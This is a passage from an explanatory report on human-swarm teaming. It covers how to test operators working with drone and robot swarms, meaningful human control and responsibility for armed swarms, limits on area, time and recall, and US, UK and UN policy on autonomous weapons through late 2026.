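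Each operator should fly with both the simple controls and the full system, because comparing each person's results on the two removes much of the effect of differences in skill. *Fluidic Body* (Eguchi, 2026) used this kind of design to compare a new swarm controller with a baseline. Each of its 17 participants completed six tasks, using both controllers in three environments. A person operated the swarm every time, so the comparison could show which controller was better but not whether the swarm needed a person. Testers should also vary the order of the versions and never give an operator the same mission twice, because she will remember where the walker was.

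Robinson and colleagues compared two of the three versions outdoors, with small teams of ground robots that bid for tasks among themselves. They ran six pairs of half-hour missions, with 16 hidden objects in each mission. An expert operator could direct the robots in one mission of each pair, and the robots explored by themselves in the other.

| Measure | Robots exploring by themselves | Operator directing robots |
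|---|---|---|
| Objects found, out of 96 | 81 | 90 |
| Ground covered | 15,937 m² | 17,714 m² |
| Safety-related emergency stops | 3 | 2 |
| Average time from detection to operator's review | 1 min 8 s | 1 min 43 s |
| Average time from review to scored report | 31 s | 1 min 41 s |

Most of the difference in objects found comes from one pair of missions, in which the operator's team found 14 and the robots alone found 7. An added obstacle had apparently left only a narrow way into part of the course, where the robots got stuck without an operator's help. Over the other five pairs, the operator's team found 76 objects and the robots alone found 74. Without that obstacle, the test would have suggested that the robots hardly needed an operator.

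Both operators reported more mental demand and effort when they directed the robots, and they took longer to deal with the robots' pictures. An operator reviewed the pictures and submitted the reports even when the robots explored by themselves, so the experiment measured the benefit of steering, not of human judgement. The difference of one emergency stop could easily be due to chance.

### Measuring outcome, workload, awareness and recovery

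A single measure of outcome is rarely enough. In the simulated disaster searches by Ji and colleagues, the version without the operator's confirmation covered almost as much of the search area as the full system (92.3 per cent compared with 96.2 per cent), but it succeeded far less often, partly because a drone could cover most of its area and still fly into a dangerous wind zone.

Testers usually measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and one's own performance. People fill it in after the task, so it can miss a short peak in workload. Testers can also use response times and the number of pictures waiting for review, which the software records throughout the task.

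Testers can measure an operator's awareness by pausing the mission to ask questions, as Wattearachchi and colleagues did. They told participants to choose "I don't know" when unsure, which reduces lucky guesses. The questions may draw an operator's attention to something she had ignored, so some runs should have no pauses.

Testers have to cause surprises to measure how well the operator and the swarm recover from them. Twenty minutes into the valley search, they could make drone 4 report a position 80 metres from its true one. Fifteen minutes later, they could cut the radio link for ten minutes, just as another drone detects a warm shape outside the boundary. They would record how long the operator took to notice the false position, how long she took to correct it, and how much ground the search missed meanwhile. They would also check whether the drones stayed within their limits while out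 of contact and whether, once contact returned, the operator understood what had changed before she sent new orders.

Some runs should contain no fault, so that testers can count how often the commander interrupts drones that are working properly. In *Trust Aware Emergency Response for A Resilient Human-Swarm Cooperative System*, 50 online volunteers watched videos of a swarm, reported whether a fault had occurred, identified the faulty robots and rated their trust. They could not intervene, so the study did not measure recovery.

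### The HARIS simulator

Researchers at the University of Southampton built the Human And Robot Interactive Swarm simulator, or HARIS, to compare human-swarm teams with autonomous swarms. *Demonstrating Performance Benefits of Human-Swarm Teaming* (Hunt, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) describes a search in which five drones, by default, check 12 places that may contain casualties. The drones divide the places among themselves. As a drone approaches a place, the simulated picture of it becomes sharper. Without help, the drone has to fly all the way there to find out whether there is a casualty. A user who can tell sooner from the picture can save the drone the rest of the trip. Users can also reassign drones by hand.

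The score multiplies the number of classifications per minute by their accuracy. If a user classifies N places in T minutes and gets C of them right, the score is:

(N / T) × (C / N) = C / T

This score is the number of correct answers per minute. A user who gets all 12 places right in six minutes scores 2. A user who finishes in three minutes with only 7 right scores higher, at 2.33, even though the five mistakes may all be missed casualties. A rescue test should therefore report missed casualties separately.

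Hunt and colleagues used the swarm running without a person as a benchmark and expected users to beat it. They wrote that this would clearly show that even untrained users improve performance, but they reported no results from participants. Despite its title, the paper describes a way to test whether human-swarm teams perform better but doesn't provide evidence that they do. HARIS is still a practical test bed because it runs in a web browser, lets several people share a mission and can connect to physical drones.

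Participants in Hunt and colleagues' 2026 experiment on changing swarm sizes only watched clips of drones recorded with HARIS, so the experiment did not test whether a user improves on the autonomous swarm. Ji and colleagues' trials came closer to testing this, because they compared the same software with and without an operator's confirmation.

### A game for fast-changing swarms

Meyer, Pinosky and colleagues (2022) offer a different test in *A Game Benchmark for Real-Time Human-Swarm Control*. Two players each direct a simulated swarm and try to capture all of the other player's robots. A captured robot changes sides at once and follows its new player's latest order. Each player's number of robots can therefore change within seconds, and players have little time to think about individual robots. The one example game they plot lasted about three minutes.

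In the default system, players draw areas on a touchscreen where robots should gather or stay away. Each robot then works out its own movements ten times a second. Meyer and colleagues showed swarms of 6, 12 and 24 robots settling into the same three drawn patterns. They also compared this system with a flocking controller when the player wanted one loose group and one compact group. The player could draw both groups at once, but had to specify them one after the other with the flocking controller. The researchers accept that flocking may be quicker when a player wants only one group.

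These were demonstrations, and Meyer and colleagues left tests with human participants to future work. Win rates also depend on the opponent, so two laboratories can compare theirs only if their players faced the same one. Meyer and colleagues suggest a standard computer opponent, and body sensors to measure players' workload. The game would be a good test of how operators cope when they suddenly gain or lose robots. It would be less useful for preparing for a search, because players have no ambiguous pictures to judge.

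### What 300 successful runs can show

Even a well-designed test may have too few runs to reveal a rare failure. Suppose the operator and the drones complete 300 missions without a serious failure. If the missions are independent and each has the same probability p of failing, the probability of 300 successes is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence:

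p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

After 300 successes in a row, the failure rate could still be about 1 per cent. If it were any higher, that result would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of happening. When no run fails, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.

The true rate may be much lower, but 300 runs are too few to establish that. A rate of 1 per cent would matter in regular use, since it gives a 63 per cent chance of at least one failure in 100 missions. To lower the limit to 1 in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 runs without a failure, which would take 1,500 hours if each mission lasted half an hour. A single failure among the 300 runs would raise the limit to about 1.6 per cent.

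Runs by the same person may not be independent. Suppose ten operators fly 30 missions each, and a failure occurs only if an operator misunderstands a symbol on the screen. The 300 missions sample only ten people, and up to 26 per cent of operators could still misunderstand the symbol. With only two operators, as in the field missions by Robinson and colleagues, the upper limit would be 78 per cent.

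Injecting faults makes better use of a limited number of test runs. If the radio link fails in one mission in 50, then 300 ordinary missions will include about six link failures. Even if the team recovers from all six, it could still fail to recover up to 39 per cent of the time. If testers cut the link in all 300 runs and the team always recovers, that limit falls to 1 per cent. Unrecovered link failures would then affect at most about 1 mission in 5,000, if the estimate of one link failure in 50 missions is right. Operators who expect the link to fail will be better prepared than on a real mission, so testers should vary the timing and mix in other faults.

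### Why the limit lapses after a change

The calculation assumes a fixed probability of failure, but that probability is specific to a particular team in particular conditions. Going from 12 drones to 24 raises the number of pairs that could interfere with each other from 66 to 276 and gives the operator more pictures to judge. The 300 runs with 12 drones provide no direct evidence about the effects of either change.

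A software update can have the same effect. A new rule for sharing out strips may fix one fault and create another, so testers can't combine 100 runs of the new version with 300 of the old. Software that shifts tasks between the operator and the drones can change the team even without an update. Tests therefore have to cover each division of work the software may produce.

A new operator may misread a formation that her predecessor understood. After months of smooth missions, even an operator who took part in the tests may check the drones less often than she did then.

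The environment matters because the failure rate is an average over the conditions in which the team works. Suppose all 300 runs took place in clear weather, but a fifth of real missions take place in mist and the team fails in a fifth of those. The overall failure rate is then at least 4 per cent, four times the limit from the tests. Engineers can still use old results to decide what to test first, but for a new 95 per cent limit they have to count runs from zero again, unless they can show that the change doesn't affect the failure in question.

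### A framework for larger teams

*A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams*, an article in the Australian Army Journal, sets out what planners should settle before they enlarge a team. It applies the framework to the Army's "hyper-teaming" project, which combines soldiers with air and land machines for surveillance and reconnaissance. The steps come under five headings, here with examples from the valley:

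1. Agency: planners decide whether the swarm consists of independent agents, which need local goals, or acts as one agent with a global goal. Drones that only photograph their own strips have local goals, while drones that cover for one another share a global goal.
2. Goals: planners make each goal specific and measurable, give it a deadline, and choose a way to monitor it. "Search the valley" might become "photograph 95 per cent of the ground inside the boundary by dusk".
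3. Information: planners identify the information on which safety depends, decide how to check it, and make sure there is time to do so. Positions near the power line would need this treatment.
4. Communication: planners work out which people and machines must communicate, and how to coordinate their messages.
5. Interdependencies: planners map who depends on whom, then arrange to monitor the critical points. A drone that relays messages for the rest would be one.

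The article also discusses three difficulties that grow with scale: judging risk, waiting for human decisions, and keeping communication in order. To show why goals need deadlines, it compares an agent that returns data after 10 minutes with one that takes 30. In a safety-critical setting, the extra 20 minutes could make the data unusable.

Only published literature and reasoning support the framework. Psychological research on how people perform tasks gives some support to the advice to set specific goals. But the article reports no trial of the framework, so it does not show whether teams that follow the five steps fail less often than others. The framework adapts an earlier set of principles for human-machine teams, replacing ethics with information and trust with interdependence to keep to technical matters. An army using it would have to deal with trust separately, since an operator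 who relies on the swarm too much can undo a good plan.

Requiring a yes-or-no result for each goal also hides useful information. A search that covers 94 per cent of the valley and one that covers 40 per cent would both fail a 95 per cent goal. The framework has no test for whether a larger team is ready. Planners could add one by requiring the team to meet a set standard with 12 drones and injected faults before moving to 16, then repeating the test with 16.

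### Where design guidance is thin

Steane and colleagues at the technology company Thales reviewed human-factors research for advice that designers could use. They found 143 articles, kept 55 after screening and sorted those into five themes: interaction strategies, user interface design, management, operator monitoring and trust. They found very little guidance on how to design an effective partnership between operators and robots.

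The research Steane and colleagues did find was uneven. Eleven papers dealt with ways of interacting with a swarm, and five of those covered gestures, but the team expects surveillance and search missions to rely mainly on ordinary computer interfaces. In one interface study, 100 people compared a map showing 50 drones as dots with a heat map of their density, and the heat map did better on usability and acceptance. In another, operators managed four drones through an interface designed to support problem-solving, but they still had to command each drone separately. A designer could use the first result to choose a display for a large swarm, but neither result would help them decide what the screen should show when drones leave their strips for no obvious reason.

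None of the review's five themes covers testing the operator and the swarm as a team, although some of the papers may touch on it. The review probably missed some relevant work, because its search terms required a word for drones and so could exclude studies of ground robots. It also dates from 2023, before the language-model interfaces of 2025 and 2026.

### From simulation to the field

Simulation makes it practical to repeat a mission hundreds of times, but people may behave differently with real robots. In *Reality and Perceptual Gaps in Expressive Swarm Robotics*, Imran, Abdalwhab and colleagues (2026) distinguish two problems, which they studied in public performances with tabletop, flying and human-scale robots. A "reality gap" arises when differences in sensing, timing and movement make real robots behave unlike simulated ones. A "perceptual gap" is a difference between what a group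 of robots does and what people think it is doing. Engineers can check for a reality gap by comparing flight records with the simulation, but checking for a perceptual gap requires asking people what they saw.

*Investigating the effect of the reality gap on the human psychophysiological state* (Podevijn, 2016) compared people's reactions to real and simulated swarms. In one-minute sessions, 28 people from a university campus watched 20 small robots moving around them, a simulated swarm in a virtual-reality headset, and another on a screen. Skin conductance, a sign of arousal, rose above its resting level by a median of 4.91 microsiemens with the real robots, 1.54 in virtual reality and 0.77 with the screen. Heart rate did not differ significantly. The participants gave no orders and sat among the robots, so an operator far from her drones may react less strongly. But Podevijn's thesis also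 reports higher workload and longer reaction times with a real swarm than with one on a screen, so a workload limit based only on screen tests could be too high.

*Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (Dallas, Getachew and colleagues, 2026) reports a more active comparison. Fourteen people guarded computer servers in real buildings with the help of patrolling robots, and another fourteen did the same job in a virtual copy. Performance, trust and awareness did not differ significantly, although a study this small could easily miss a moderate difference. In the last trial, the workload score was 70 out of 100 in the real buildings and 58 in the virtual ones. Physical demand was higher in the real buildings, and mental demand in the virtual ones.

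Participants also worked differently in the two settings. Those in the real buildings mostly stayed in a monitoring room and described the robots as limited tools, while those in the virtual buildings patrolled more and often described the robots as assistants. Greater awareness was associated with better performance only in the virtual buildings, so the similar link that Wattearachchi and colleagues found with simulated robots may not hold with real ones. The experiment used a few patrolling robots rather than a swarm, but it shows that people can get similar scores while working in different ways.

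The studies also include few people like those an army or rescue service would employ, who have trained on a system but did not develop it. *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces (2025)*, which appears to report the same tablet study as Wattearachchi and colleagues, describes its 31 participants as mainly students. In *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios*, only 3 of the 18 volunteers had relevant professional expertise. By contrast, the two operators in the field missions by Robinson and colleagues each had about 100 hours of experience, and the OFFSET commanders had helped to build their system.

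Students' results could underestimate how well a team would perform, because a trained commander knows the mission and has seen more formations. They could also overestimate it, because a student in a two-hour experiment has no time to become complacent and nobody is hurt if the search fails. Researchers could check this by giving students and trained commanders the same simulated missions, then repeating some in the field with the commanders. If both groups did better with the same interface, researchers could reasonably use students to choose between similar designs. But they would still need runs with trained commanders, real robots and realistic conditions to estimate how often a team will fail in service.

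## Human control, responsibility and limits on the swarm

Tests can estimate how often a commander and a swarm will fail together, but people must still decide how much control the commander must keep and who is responsible for failures. In the valley, the worst likely result is that the drones miss the walker. A swarm that can use force may kill a civilian, so international humanitarian law, the rules for armed conflict, also applies. According to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), parties to a conflict must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them.

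### What meaningful human control requires

"Meaningful human control" is the requirement that humans keep enough understanding, influence and responsibility over a system's use of force. Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons policy, helped to bring the phrase into the debate. Its 2016 briefing by Richard Moyes, *Key Elements of Meaningful Human Control*, set out four elements:

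- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent.
- The user has accurate information about the intended outcome, the technology and the place where it will operate.
- A person makes a judgement in time to affect what happens, and can still intervene afterwards.
- Somebody is accountable for the result.

In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control. "Tracking" means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. "Tracing" means that its actions can be traced to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and accepts that others may hold them responsible.

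For example, the operator in the valley tells the drones to avoid a cliff because climbers are hanging from ropes there. The drones track her reason, and not just her instruction, if they also keep away from climbers on a different cliff or alert her to them. The tracing condition is met if she knew how close the drones might fly to people and accepted that she would have to answer for it.

The two accounts differ on when a person must be able to exercise control. Article 36 asks for a person who can act while events are unfolding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow control through good design, so a system that nobody can stop after launch might still meet their conditions.

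Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, argues that keeping a human in the loop is not enough, because the person who makes the final decision to strike may still have lost track of the situation or may accept the machine's advice uncritically. She also found that scholars use "meaningful human control" to mean several things, including a legal mechanism and a design principle, so she used the plainer phrase "human control" instead.

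### Twenty recommendations in two minutes

Suppose software sends a commander 20 recommendations to use force and gives her two minutes to approve them, or six seconds each. She is in the loop because nothing happens without her approval, but she may have very little control.

The operator in the valley needs 20 seconds to judge a picture. At that speed, the commander could judge six of the 20 recommendations in two minutes and would have to approve or reject the other 14 without looking at them. Suppose two of the 20 are wrong, she chooses six at random and she recognises every mistake she sees. If she approves the rest unseen, there is a 92 per cent chance that she approves at least one wrong recommendation. Judging all 20 would take her 6 minutes and 40 seconds, so the command node would need four people to finish in two minutes.

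The arrangement lacks Article 36's element of timely judgement, even if the software is reliable and the information on the screen is correct. More information could make this worse, because she would need time to read it. Tracking also fails if she has a reason to refuse that the software doesn't account for. She may have heard over the radio that an ambulance is heading to one of the places, but she can't act on this unless she has time to connect the message with the right recommendation.

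Tracing responsibility may lead to someone other than the commander. She understands that she is approving things she hasn't judged, but the person who chose the two-minute limit may have had a better chance to prevent the problem. An inquiry that looked only at who pressed the button would miss the decision to set that limit.

A fixed minimum time for every decision would be a poor safeguard, because six seconds can be enough for some. If the 20 recommendations in a search are all proposals to replace drones with low batteries, the operator can approve one rule for all of them. Someone who has watched the same slope for an hour may need only a moment to confirm what is there. In exercises, trainers could mix wrong recommendations with correct ones and count how many of the wrong ones the commander rejects at the required speed. During a mission, any recommendation to use force that the commander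 has not judged by the deadline should lapse.

### A reassignment nobody foresaw

In another hypothetical case, an armed swarm must check that an area is free of civilians before the operator may approve any use of force. The commander gives this job to the robot with the best camera. During the mission, that robot is well placed to relay messages, so the swarm makes it a relay and gives the check to a robot with a poorer camera. Every robot follows its rules, but neither the designers nor the testers anticipated this swap. The operator sees "area clear" and approves the use of force.

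The commander has plenty of time, but she doesn't know that the check is worse than she thinks. Tracking fails because she chose the first robot for its camera, while the software chose its replacement only by position and availability. If the designers had made a good camera a condition of the job, the swarm could have given the check to another suitable robot or reported that none was free, without anyone having to foresee this particular exchange.

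Tracing does not require such exact foresight either. A designer or commander need only have understood that jobs could pass between robots of unequal ability, and accepted responsibility for allowing it. If nobody had considered this, the tracing condition would fail even though a human gave the final approval.

Requiring the operator to approve every reassignment would be a bad remedy. *Swarm Robotics*, a 2020 study by Ekelhof and Persi Paoli for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, describes direct control of individual robots in a swarm as impossible and counterproductive. Designers can't list every reassignment in advance, but they can set conditions for important jobs and show the operator which robot did the check.

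### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for harm caused by learning machines whose behaviour their makers and users could not predict or control. Applied to swarms, the argument runs as follows:

1. A person is responsible for harm only if they could foresee and control what caused it.
2. A swarm's emergent behaviour comes from interactions among the robots, and nobody can foresee or control it.
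3. Therefore, nobody is responsible for harm caused by emergent behaviour.

The argument depends on what "foresee" and "control" mean. An owner who lets a dangerous dog loose in a playground doesn't know which child it will bite and can't stop it once it has run off, but is still responsible because an attack was foreseeable and a lead would have prevented it. If responsibility requires only this general kind of foresight and earlier control, the premise about emergent behaviour is usually false. A commander may not be able to predict a formation but still know that drones sometimes leave their posts, and she can keep them out of places where that would be dangerous.

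If foresight means predicting the exact event, the premise about emergence is more plausible, but the premise about responsibility is too strict because it would excuse the dog's owner. Even with this meaning, the premise about emergence is disputable. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli report that some experts consider emergent behaviour inherently unpredictable, while others think people can predict simple forms of it, or control it through design and modelling.

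The British systems engineer Tony Gillespie proposes a practical way to address the responsibility gap. Commanders answer for deploying the system and for the limits they set, and designers answer for known risks. If designers tell a commander that they have tested a swarm only in clear weather and she sends it out in mist, she is responsible for taking that risk. If the designers knew that the swarm lost track of people in mist and did not tell her, they are responsible. If nobody knew because nobody had tested the swarm in mist, an investigator should ask whether a competent team would have tested it.

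The division of responsibility also depends on how much choice the system gives the commander. Verbruggen compares two American air defence systems, drawing on Scharre. Commanders using Aegis, a naval system, write instructions for each mission that limit how the crew may use it. Operators of Patriot, a land-based system, choose among modes that its makers programmed. It is fairer to hold a commander responsible for limits she wrote than for a mode she could only select. Verbruggen has the same concern about plays, the named plans a swarm operator chooses from, because they reflect the designers' intentions more than the operator's.

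A small gap in responsibility can remain when the designers have tested carefully and disclosed what they knew, and the commander has set sensible limits, but the swarm still causes harm that no competent person would have expected. In that case it may be right to blame no one. A state can still owe compensation, because international law holds it responsible for violations by its armed forces whether or not a court convicts an individual. Calling the harm an accident doesn't excuse anyone who repeats the mission unchanged, because the risk is now known.

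Verbruggen also writes that when many machines and people work in a network, everyone may feel less responsible for the result. She asks whether it is just to hold operators fully accountable for a weapon they struggle to control. An organisation can address both problems by recording before launch who accepted each risk and how much each person could do about it. Operators should be accountable for an intervention they had the time and information to make, but not for one that required them to judge a recommendation in six seconds.

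### Whether the law needs rethinking

Hälterlein argues that swarms call for rethinking the law to move beyond what he regards as the dichotomies and human-centred assumptions of international humanitarian law. This fits his account of the commander and swarm as a hybrid system. If behaviour arises from people, robots and their surroundings together, a law based on a person who decides and a weapon that carries out the decision may describe events badly.

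Some existing procedures fit swarms poorly. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, courts can convict commanders who fail to prevent crimes by their subordinates, but a drone cannot commit a crime. States must review the legality of new weapons while developing or acquiring them, but a swarm may get new software or work out new arrangements later. Verbruggen notes that legal advisers normally assess an attack before launch, and pilots and drone operators check again just before the final engagement. Slow communications and simple sensors make this second check harder with a swarm. If the swarm also devises its own way of carrying out the mission, nobody can guarantee that its plan will comply with the law.

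These problems call for changes in procedure, but they do not show that the law should stop placing duties on people. Armed forces could repeat a legal review after a major software change and forbid a swarm to adopt plans outside the range they reviewed. In UN talks in 2019, states also adopted 11 guiding principles for autonomous weapons, including that they can't transfer accountability to machines. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli consider these principles relevant to swarms. If courts treated a swarm as responsible for its actions, a commander could blame something that cannot pay compensation or serve a sentence. Hälterlein's claim is therefore more convincing as a criticism of how lawyers describe decisions than as a reason to move responsibility away from humans.

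### Limits on area, time and action

The commander can set limits before launch so that she keeps some control even when she can't follow every choice the swarm makes. During tests of the Perdix swarm, US Air Force planners asked for a flight plan for each drone, although the drones chose their own paths in flight. According to Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, the planners had to learn to specify a "box" instead, an idea already familiar from some crewed missions.

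Six kinds of limit are useful, but they differ in how well they survive changes in the swarm and the loss of communications.

| Limit | When the swarm adapts | When communications fail |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Holds if each robot checks the boundary itself | Holds with a boundary stored on board, unless the robot has the wrong position |
| Duration | Holds if the whole group has one end time | Holds if each robot has a reliable clock |
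| Permitted actions | Holds for each robot, but not for the group's combined effect | Holds for each robot, but limits on group numbers may fail |
| Target classes | Depends on how reliably the robots still recognise each class | The list remains, but the commander can't correct a mistake |
| Behaviour on lost contact | Holds if no robot can change the rule | Works if the robots recognise that they have lost contact |
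| Recall | Holds if it overrides every other task, though it may take time | Fails unless permission to continue expires by itself |

An area limit needs a margin for error. If a drone's position estimate can be wrong by 30 metres, and the drone travels at 5 metres a second and needs 4 seconds to turn back, it should start to turn at least 50 metres inside the line that it must not cross. False satellite signals could make the error much larger, so the drone also needs a way to recognise an implausible position. Even a perfect boundary does not limit what the drones do inside it or prevent people from walking into the area after launch.

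A time limit restricts how long the drones can rely on old information. Setting it separately for each drone isn't enough, because drones can pass tasks to one another. If each of the twelve search drones can fly for 40 minutes and six fly at a time, the group can search for 80 minutes without recharging, while a commander might expect everything to stop after 40. A single fixed end time for the whole group prevents this, however the drones divide the work.

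The same kind of whitelist that checks a language model's plans can limit which actions the drones may take. However, actions that are harmless individually can be harmful in combination. Each drone may have permission to climb for a better radio signal, but if all twelve climb together, they may fill the airspace that a rescue helicopter needs. The operator could allow no more than three drones above a certain height at once, but if the drones lose contact with one another, they cannot count how many are above it. She could avoid this problem by giving permission to three named drones before launch, although no other drone could then replace them.

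Target classes are the weakest of the limits that the robots can carry on board. A list of target classes is useful only if the software recognises what is on it. If one robot mislabels an object and the others accept its label without checking, the mistake spreads through the whole swarm. Even a correct label may not be enough. For example, the law protects a surrendering soldier who was a lawful target an hour earlier. A list written before launch can't account for that change, and the commander can't tell the robots about it if communications have failed.

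If the drones in the valley lose contact, the lost-link rule lets them finish the search inside the boundary without changing its aim. An armed swarm needs a stricter rule that forbids any new use of force until contact returns. The designer also has to define when contact is lost, since a few drones may still receive messages while the others do not. An opponent can trigger the rule deliberately by jamming the radio, so the designer should choose a safe response, such as returning by a route that doesn't endanger anyone, and accept that jamming may end the mission.

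Recall depends on communications more than any other limit does, and commanders may need it most when something has already gone wrong. Verbruggen cites researchers who think it may be difficult to abort a mission if a swarm begins to act dangerously. She also argues that a swarm needs some control after launch, because it can still take many different actions and its members respond to one another. A recall order should therefore override every other task and reach each robot directly where possible. If six robots have to relay the order in turn and each takes two seconds, the robot at the end of the chain will receive it after 12 seconds and will still have to turn back.

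Designers can make recall work without a radio link by letting permission expire. For example, the command node sends a signed, time-stamped message every few seconds, and each drone may continue for five minutes after the latest message was sent. If the commander wants to stop the mission but her radio has failed, the drones stop within five minutes. Shortening the period to one minute would stop them sooner, but any break in contact longer than a minute would also end the mission. The drones must check when each message was sent, or neighbours passing on an old message could keep the mission going indefinitely.

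The swarm still needs testing even with these limits. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli expect armed forces to restrict swarms strictly in real environments if they can't verify and trust the swarms' emergent behaviour. A small area and a short mission expose fewer people to unverified behaviour, but the commander can't tell from these limits what the swarm will do to the people still in the area.

### American and British policy

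The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human in the loop for every attack. A system must complete its engagements within a time and area that match the intentions of its commander and operator, or else stop or request further instructions. Senior officials must also review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

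"Appropriate" allows different levels of control in different settings. A defensive system that shoots down missiles over an empty sea may need less human judgement during each engagement than a system in a town. But the word does not give designers a measurable standard. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (July 2026) called for an update to the definitions amid disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means.

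In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its separate doctrine on how the forces select targets, without announcing the change. Bloomberg journalists reviewed the text, and NDTV carries their report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to systems in which AI initiates them while a human monitors, which would put the human on the loop. It also suggests that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems", but warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines.

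Asked about the change, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human was always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The official was describing current practice and the new chapter is about the future, so both accounts can be true, but the official's assurance doesn't rule out a later change. Preparations for wider use of autonomous systems are also under way. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that officials had set deadlines for a command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

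British policy also leaves the form of control open. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the Ministry of Defence accepted that weapons may include AI but required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Depending on the circumstances, a person could provide that involvement by setting limits before launch or by approving an individual attack. The ministry would have to decide which of these it requires for a swarm, and whether that requirement changes when the communications link fails.

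### The UN talks and the November conference

Governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. One of their 2019 principles calls for human-machine interaction that ensures compliance with international law, but allows this interaction to take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found that states interpreted this principle very differently. Some wanted direct control over a weapon at all times, while others thought it might be enough for humans to design it and set its operating limits.

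States have also disagreed about the wording. Verbruggen reports that Russia considered the focus on "meaningful human control" politicising and the United States considered it divisive. A 2025 paper for the talks, listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, instead refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

In 2023 governments asked a group of experts to draft elements of a possible instrument by consensus, without deciding its legal form in advance (United Nations, 2025). The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. The convention's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 November, could then build on the agreed text.

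Before the conference, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument to prohibit or restrict these weapons. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reported that around 100 countries supported binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. In *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters at the midpoint.

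The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so a majority was not enough. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reported that Russia's procedural objections had forced several formal meetings to be cancelled, and that negotiators reached a compromise only after working through the night. Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate" in the mandate. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, said they settled on "develop".

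The agreement of 21 November gives the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. It does not ban any weapon or require any new form of human control. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as calling it a "significant achievement" that leaves a binding treaty possible. The agreement fell short of the Secretary-General's aim of a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Until governments agree on something stronger, existing humanitarian law and national policies continue to apply to swarms.

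### The case for new bans and the case against

Most supporters of new law want to ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes compliance with humanitarian law, wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people. Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), the ICRC called on states to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

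Supporters of a prohibition argue that a person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know whom it will strike, or when and where. The law requires judgements about people and circumstances that can change after launch, and a sensor may not detect the facts those judgements depend on. National policies that call for "appropriate" control let each government decide what is enough, including governments under pressure to act faster. A clear prohibition would apply the same minimum to all parties and make it harder to excuse a bad system after the fact.

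Swarms strengthen this case because they let a few people direct a lot of force. An army that needs a trained person to judge every attack is limited by how many people it can train, but a swarm could remove much of that limit. Article 36's *Swarms* (2019) describes fears that very large numbers of armed mini-drones could become "scalable weapons of mass destruction". The UN human rights office has warned that weapons targeting people could become easier for armed groups and criminals to obtain unless states prohibit them. A treaty could reduce the number of manufacturers and the supply of finished weapons, even though it wouldn't bind criminals.

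Opponents of a new treaty can reply that humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, whatever technology an army uses. If a commander can't limit a swarm's effects as the law requires, the law already prohibits her from using it. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the United States argued that autonomous functions could reduce harm to civilians, for instance by making weapons more accurate. If so, a ban based on how a weapon makes decisions might remove a system that causes fewer deaths than the older weapon used in its place.

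Opponents of a ban on autonomous weapons can also argue that it would be difficult to verify. Two identical drones may differ only in whether their software requires human approval before an attack, and an update could change that after an inspection. A state that obeyed the ban might face an opponent that secretly did not. Requiring a person to approve each response could also leave soldiers and civilians without a defence against very fast attacks. Governments still disagree about which weapons count as autonomous, so opponents can argue that binding rules would either be too vague to enforce or cover systems that most states consider acceptable.

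The argument that existing law is enough is weaker for swarms than for a single weapon with familiar effects. Existing law forbids indiscriminate attacks, but it sets no standard for how much testing would justify a commander's belief that 100 interacting robots will stay within their limits. The argument that compliance would be hard to verify is stronger, because inspectors can't see a robot's software rules from the outside. Governments could require makers to keep test records and mission logs for inspectors to examine, although a state determined to cheat could hide or alter them.

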